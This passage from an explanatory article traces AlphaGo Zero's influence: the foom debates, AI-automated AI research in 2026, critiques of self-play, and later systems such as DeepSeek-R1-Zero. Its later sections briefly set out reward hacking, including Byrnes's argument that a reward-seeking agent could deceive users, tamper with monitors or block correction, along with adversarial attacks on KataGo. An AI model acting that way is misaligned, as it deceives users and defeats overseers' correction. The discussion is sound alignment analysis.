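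A reply pointed to another post, in which Christiano listed three possible remedies: searching deliberately for inputs that make the network misbehave and training on them, proving mathematically that it stays within certain limits, and inspecting how it works inside. He thought all three looked very difficult, but had seen no "convincing deal-breakers". The objector still doubted that a system built under such restrictions could keep up with one built without them, and gave only a 10% chance that OpenAI could build the safe kind in less than five times as long as the other. Christiano was far more hopeful, and in 2017 had put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work for state-of-the-art systems at "perhaps as high as 50%".

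Another gap in the analogy is that every game of Go ends with a winner, even when both players move at random, and this result corrects the network's mistakes. A system that answers questions by consulting copies of itself may get no such correction. One participant in the discussion granted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" for this reason, and more likely to be stable. Christiano's post is therefore a good account of how repeated amplification can build skill, but it offers much less evidence that amplification can preserve good intentions.

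### Later disputes, 2020 to 2023

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on forecasting at OpenAI, reread Yudkowsky's post and commented that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They had a simple standard design, yet with enough computing power they outdid many specialised programs, and GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 mainly by being bigger. Kokotajlo was less sure that OpenAI was far ahead of its competitors. A year later he judged that GPT-3 had led the field by a year or two.

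The comparison with the GPT models supports Yudkowsky's view on simplicity, since a single design did many different tasks. But those models learned from what people had written, which supports Hanson's view on the importance of content.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the size of AlphaGo's jump in September 2021. Christiano, who expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. He put DeepMind's best program about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. He called it AlphaZero, but his chart came from the AlphaGo Zero paper. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of about five, so the program had come 11 years early. Some of the gain came from using more hardware during play, and ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate differences. His final guess was that the program had come about ten years early,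 twice his estimate earlier in the conversation.

Christiano agreed that there had been a big jump, but he didn't think it told them much about AI that would transform the economy. Very few people had been investing in Go, so a well-funded team could easily get far ahead. Where a lot of money is at stake, he argued, many teams will already have tried the obvious improvements, and progress will be smoother. He compared this to the semiconductor industry. Yudkowsky thought the decisive AI might look more like the first aeroplane or the atomic bomb, and said later that year that it could come out of a line of research that others had neglected. Neither of them could settle this by looking at Go, because they disagreed about whether the final steps towards very powerful AI would happen in a crowded field.

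Christiano granted that "if AI-improving-AI was like AlphaZero, then it would happen extremely fast". He also described the fastest takeoff he found plausible, though he thought it unlikely. In it, AI's output doubles once a year while people do the research. Then AI takes over, and the next doubling takes six months and the one after that three. If the times kept halving, any number of further doublings would take no more than 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months in total. Real progress would run into some limit before then, but the sum shows why people worry so much about AI taking over the research.

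That autumn, Yudkowsky also told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that his mistake in the debate with Hanson had been to concentrate on self-improvement and miss the "more boring way" for AI to advance quickly, which was to run a learning algorithm on thousands of chips. He still thought a sufficiently capable AI would foom. Ngo replied that anyone told in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding the risk. He argued that another surprise would likewise make Yudkowsky's newer claims about the dangers of goal-directed AI harder to believe.

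*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) reviews the two men's predictions from 2008 to 2013 and gives Hanson a slight lead. Yudkowsky had been right to dismiss Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, which Hanson had thought promising. But he had played down the importance of computing power, and had once guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 1996. Hanson did better on computing power, and in expecting AI designs to converge and improvements to spread between projects.

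On human knowledge, the review counts AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky. It gives more weight to GPT-4, the most general AI of the time, which learned from a large part of everything people have written. It leaves the question open because nobody could yet say which program was the better guide to future AI. One commenter would have given the point to Hanson, arguing that game-playing programs were the exception. The same commenter thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how general the designs of AI systems would be, and Hanson on how much computing and money those systems would need.

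### AI research by AI in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing part of the work of making better AI. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

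This is not yet full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses that definition and says "We are not there yet." People still chose the goals and decided which results to trust.

Some of the work is a lot like Go, though. As a test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI, and Claude has to make the program run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude can try a change, time it and try again, with a clear score each time. In May 2025, Claude made the program about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, it made the program about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

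Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor decision and asked Claude for the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, rated the model's choice above the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. This shows improvement between models, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic only chose moments when the researcher had decided poorly.

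In the loop at Anthropic, unlike AlphaGo Zero's, the AI helps to change the methods that will produce its successor. But Anthropic's loop lacks two things that made AlphaGo Zero's progress so fast. A lab has no single score for judging whether one AI is better than another in every way that matters. And AlphaGo Zero could finish millions of games in three days, while testing a new idea on a large model can occupy expensive computers for much longer.

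Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* how much this loop was already speeding up progress. They started from an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

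They now think AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, one of the group, had earlier given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The new pace also put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that many readers had taken as a bold forecast. One of the group's calculations extends the recent trend in a straight line, without any further speed-up from AI. It still gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its inputs, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on AI speeding up its own development.

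It depends heavily on METR's estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a multiplying scale, a doubling gives 2^0.8, about 1.7, which matches the group's figure. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end and 2.4 at the high end. At 1.2, AI would be a useful assistant to researchers, and at 2.4 it would already be responsible for most of the progress. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had warned earlier in the year that public evidence was too thin to measure or forecast this kind of automation, because nearly all of it came from what companies chose to release. The centre's researchers thought it might be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

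## The result in arguments over general learning

DeepMind claimed that people could apply AlphaGo Zero's learning method to problems for which good human examples don't exist, because the method needs none. The company never suggested that AlphaGo Zero itself could do anything except play Go. The researchers concluded in their *Nature* paper that pure reinforcement learning is "fully feasible, even in the most challenging of domains". Silver and Hassabis put it more cautiously in the blog post.

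A general method can still produce narrow programs. If a new program has to be trained from nothing for each task, each program may know only its own task. A general program would use what it learned on one task in the next. AlphaGo Zero was evidence about the method, and critics who pointed out how little the program could do were often disputing a claim that DeepMind hadn't made.

### Objections in 2017 and 2018

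In his commentary in *Nature*, Singh called the result one of the biggest advances so far in applying reinforcement learning, and he expected the method to work on other tasks. But he thought the program itself was "extremely limited in what it knows", even compared with animals. He didn't say which other tasks he had in mind or what would make a task suitable.

Gary Marcus had already told NPR that DeepMind's designers had put human knowledge into the algorithm. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, set out the argument in full. He treated what a mind can do as a function of four things:

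cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing the world, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be tiny, so nearly all of the system's ability would come from experience. Besides the rules and the layout of the board, AlphaGo Zero had tree search from the start. Marcus thought the tree search mattered most, because DeepMind's programmers wrote it and the program did not have to learn it.

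Marcus's best evidence was a comparison with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games. That program received only the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. It had no rules and no tree search, so it was much closer to a blank slate, and Marcus doubted that it could have learned to play Go well. He suspected, without offering evidence, that DeepMind had tried this and not reported the failure. The comparison still holds up fairly well. According to *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), researchers had solved Go only with "model-based" learning, in which a program uses a model of the game to plan ahead, while most successes in other famous test games came without such a model.

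Marcus also argued from biology. Newborn chicks seem to recognise faces, and human infants can keep track of objects very early. If evolution builds so much into animals, he wrote, it may be foolish to make every AI system learn everything from scratch. This part of his case is weaker, since brains might have built-in structure for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as the danger of learning to walk on a cliff. Marcus accepted that the question was open. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had taken the opposite side in a debate with him that October. Marcus had listed ten things an AI might need built in, including causality and the representation of objects, and LeCun thought none of them had to be.

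Andrey Kurenkov, an AI researcher, was more concerned that Go is a convenient problem. In *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI*, he argued that Go has "every property that makes a learning task easy". Nothing in Go happens by chance, both players can see everything, and the board doesn't change while a player is thinking. A computer can simulate a game with little computation and score it exactly. The only difficulty he acknowledged was the enormous number of possible moves. Go is therefore a very hard example of the easiest kind of problem, and we can infer little about the other kinds from success at it.

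Kurenkov also doubted that learning from scratch was a sensible goal. A person who takes up Go reads the rules, asks for advice and thinks back to similar games. AlphaGo Zero could do none of this, which is partly why it needed so many games. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* extends this criticism into an argument for giving learning systems prior knowledge and instruction.

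Researchers who worked on messier problems tended to agree about simulation. Chelsea Finn, who was then training robot arms at Berkeley, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that all the self-play successes came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A simulator can teach a robot arm basic physics, but it gets the details of touch wrong, so the arm still has to practise screwing on real bottle caps. Hassabis didn't really dispute this. In December 2018 remarks that appear in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, he called board games "quite easy in some ways" because the result of each move is so well specified.

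### From chess to proteins

DeepMind's own next step was AlphaZero, which used one algorithm and one network design for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), reported these results:

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
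| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | won 61% of games |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that people had refined by hand over years. DeepMind's team used the same settings for all three games, apart from the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for adjusting the network. The network's design didn't suit chess well, because it detects the same local patterns everywhere on the board, while in chess a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can act across the whole board. AlphaZero still beat both programs, so the method didn't depend on a special feature of Go.

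All three games are still of the same type, with two players, no luck and no hidden information. Marcus had said that the method would probably work for exactly this type of game and would do worse the more a task differed from it. The program also did not become general, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well.

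DeepMind dealt with another objection with MuZero, which it described in *Nature* in 2020. When looking ahead, MuZero's tree search used learned predictions of the reward, the likely winner and the best next moves, rather than rules supplied by researchers. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set new records on Atari games. It used the same method throughout, with separately trained networks. The investment firm Sequoia Capital's article *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence* presents MuZero as a move towards problems that lack a perfect simulator.

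That is true of MuZero's planning but much less true of its training. MuZero could play the real game on a computer any number of times, with the legal moves and the winner supplied by the game. It had to learn how a game behaves, which Silver had said in 2017 the method would eventually need to do, but it did not have to learn from a world that is slow, expensive or dangerous to practise in.

StarCraft II is a war game in which, unlike in Go, players act at the same time and can't see most of the map. DeepMind went back to human examples for AlphaStar, its StarCraft program. AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from about 971,000 recorded games, then improved by playing against a league of other versions of itself. By 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Imitation got AlphaStar past the stage of random play, which hardly ever produces a sensible plan in StarCraft because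 a game involves thousands of small actions.

Complicated games may not require human examples. Kurenkov had described Dota 2, a team video game with hidden information, as far beyond what AI could manage. OpenAI's program beat the world champions at it in April 2019, having learned by self-play from random weights. But OpenAI's engineers helped by limiting the choice of characters and giving the program small rewards during play, such as for collecting gold, so that it didn't have to learn only from who won. The reward therefore supplied some of the human knowledge that AlphaStar got from recorded games.

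Protein folding was the first application that Silver and Hassabis named in 2017. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment and placed in a public database. Quanta Magazine had suggested in 2018 that a machine might instead learn to fold proteins as a game, by repeatedly trying to beat its own best score. AlphaFold also trained on some of its own confident predictions, but this was not self-play, because it had no opponent and no game result to show whether a prediction was right.

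The reason is that nobody had a quick and reliable way to score a guess. A Go program can finish a game in minutes, and the rules determine who won. Someone has to check a predicted protein shape against a measured one, which may take years to obtain. AlphaFold is therefore poor evidence for the 2017 claim, even though it is probably the most useful thing DeepMind has made. Like AlphaGo Zero, though, it was not limited by the skill of human experts, because the structures it learned from were measurements rather than experts' guesses.

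Researchers trained programs solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest successors to AlphaGo Zero, and found unusual positions in which it lost games that a competent amateur would have won. The attacking programs were bad at Go in general, and a human player could learn their method. Nobody outside DeepMind can run the same test on AlphaGo Zero, but KataGo learned in much the same way. Self-play gives a program a lot of practice in the positions that its own play leads to and very little in others. KataGo was superhuman in the sense that it beat everyone who played normally, which is a narrower achievement than understanding the game.

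### Language models and answers that can be checked

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models start by learning from human writing, which gives them broad abilities. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make them better at particular things. For some years, most of that reinforcement was based on people's opinions of the answers. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek took an approach closer to AlphaGo Zero's with a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

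DeepSeek started with a model that had already learned from human text. It skipped the usual next stage, in which a model studies worked examples of good reasoning, and went directly to reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program could check. The model wrote several attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer was right (and a smaller matter, the format, also counted). Training then compared each attempt with the others:

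advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. On the AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. It learned to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps, although no one had shown it how. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added some worked examples back into the training of R1, the version it released as its main product.

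The same formula shows why the human text was necessary. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing. A network with random weights would produce gibberish in every attempt and never improve. Most problems rarely reward random attempts, but in Go a random player facing another random player wins about half its games, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from on the first day.

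Language models also get much less information from each success. According to *Eric Jang*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode about rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools, simple reinforcement learning has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) in an attempt made the difference. DeepSeek's method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whether it was part of the key insight or a pointless detour. AlphaGo Zero's tree search, by contrast, gave the network a better set of probabilities to copy at every move.

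DeepSeek still needed people to supply the problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system that sets its own. One language model both proposes small programming tasks and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the result. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one. With 3 as the input, the output is 7. The model can make three kinds of task out of this:

- Given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
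- Given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs and outputs, write the program.

The proposer earns nothing for a task that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong. Otherwise its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a task solved in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. This encourages problems that are hard but solvable, roughly as a self-play opponent in Go is always about as strong as the player. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the system raised the average score over a set of coding and mathematics tests by about 10 percentage points. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which it had not been trained on directly. It did slightly better than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had chosen. "Zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this stage of training, since the model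 had already been trained on a great deal of human text and code.

Later systems have tried to do without the code runner, with mixed results. One approach is to ask the model the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. This works as long as the model is usually right, but it also rewards consistent mistakes. *SPADE* (2026), in a survey of this work, mentions that one such system, R-Zero, plateaued, and that another got past the plateau by drawing its problems from an outside body of knowledge. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) uses rewards for long tasks that break down into parts a program can verify. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (November 2026) still describes self-play on "open-world and unverifiable tasks" as a "blue-sky" research direction.

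It is fairly clear by now that the method works where success is easy to check and hard to dispute, as with a won game, a proof verified by computer or a program that passes its tests. The learner can be wrong millions of times and still get reliable information about which attempts to build on. If success is a matter of opinion, more practice may only make the learner better at pleasing the judge. Even a mechanical check can have gaps, because a program may pass a badly written test without doing its job. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington gave Quanta Magazine an early example of a measurable but badly chosen goal. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was supposed to engage people on Twitter in 2016, and racist insults turned out to do this best.

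### "The Era of Experience"

David Silver thinks that a verdict of this kind is available for many more problems. He made the case in April 2025 with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that AI had nearly used up the human data that could still improve a strong system. That data also doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. They wrote that a system trained on the human reasoning of a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and would have needed experiments to get any further.

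They want AI agents to learn over long periods from the effects of their own actions. The rewards should be "grounded", meaning they come from what happens and not from a person's opinion of a plan in advance. For example, it is better to bake a cake and ask whoever eats it than to judge the recipe by reading it. Grounded rewards could include exam results, heart rates, energy use or the strength of a new material. For a goal such as getting fitter, a neural network could combine several measurements into one reward and adjust the mixture when the user was unhappy with the result.

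Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language so that a computer can check each step. It began with about 100,000 proofs by people, then generated 100 million more. In 2024 it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the system "AlphaZero-inspired". It is a good example of a system's own experience exceeding the human data it started with, but it did not learn from scratch, and mathematical work can be checked more reliably than work in any other subject.

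Silver and Sutton write that AlphaZero and similar systems never progressed from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended ones with many vague rewards. Language models took over because human text covers a wide range of tasks. But the two think that systems lost the ability to discover their own knowledge in the process. Silver made a similar point that month in "Is Human Data Enough?", an episode of DeepMind's podcast. He compared human data to a fossil fuel that gave AI a head start but will run out, and experience to a fuel that a system can keep producing for itself.

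Silver and Sutton deny that imitation "in isolation" can produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. That part of their argument is easier to accept than it looks, because by 2025 the leading companies were already adding reinforcement learning to models first trained on human text. The disagreement is over whether starting from human text helps or hinders. The Decoder reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect much more progress from language models.

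The most serious reply came from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. He largely agreed that reinforcement learning could lead to very powerful AI, which was why the essay worried him. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argued that Silver and Sutton had not described a reward that a very capable agent could safely pursue. An agent rewarded for a user's satisfaction has a reason to deceive or pressure the user into reporting it, and an agent rewarded based on a heart-rate monitor has a reason to tamper with the monitor. Letting users correct the reward helps only while the agent can't get more reward by preventing the correction. These problems don't arise in Go, because AlphaGo Zero could get its reward only by winning the game.

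Silver is now testing his side of the argument. Fortune (2026) reported that he left DeepMind in January 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest ever first round of venture funding. Its backers include Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund. According to Kahn (2026), three of Silver's new colleagues worked with him on AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was also among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. That approach would automate some of the design work that Marcus counted as built-in human knowledge.

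Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes the plan as reinforcement learning with "no pre-training, no human data", a stricter rule than AlphaStar, AlphaProof or DeepSeek-R1-Zero followed. Ineffable's agents will therefore need environments in which a complete beginner succeeds often enough to learn. Human text solved this problem for language models, and Go met the requirement without special design. Ineffable's environments will also have to be rich enough to teach the agents science.
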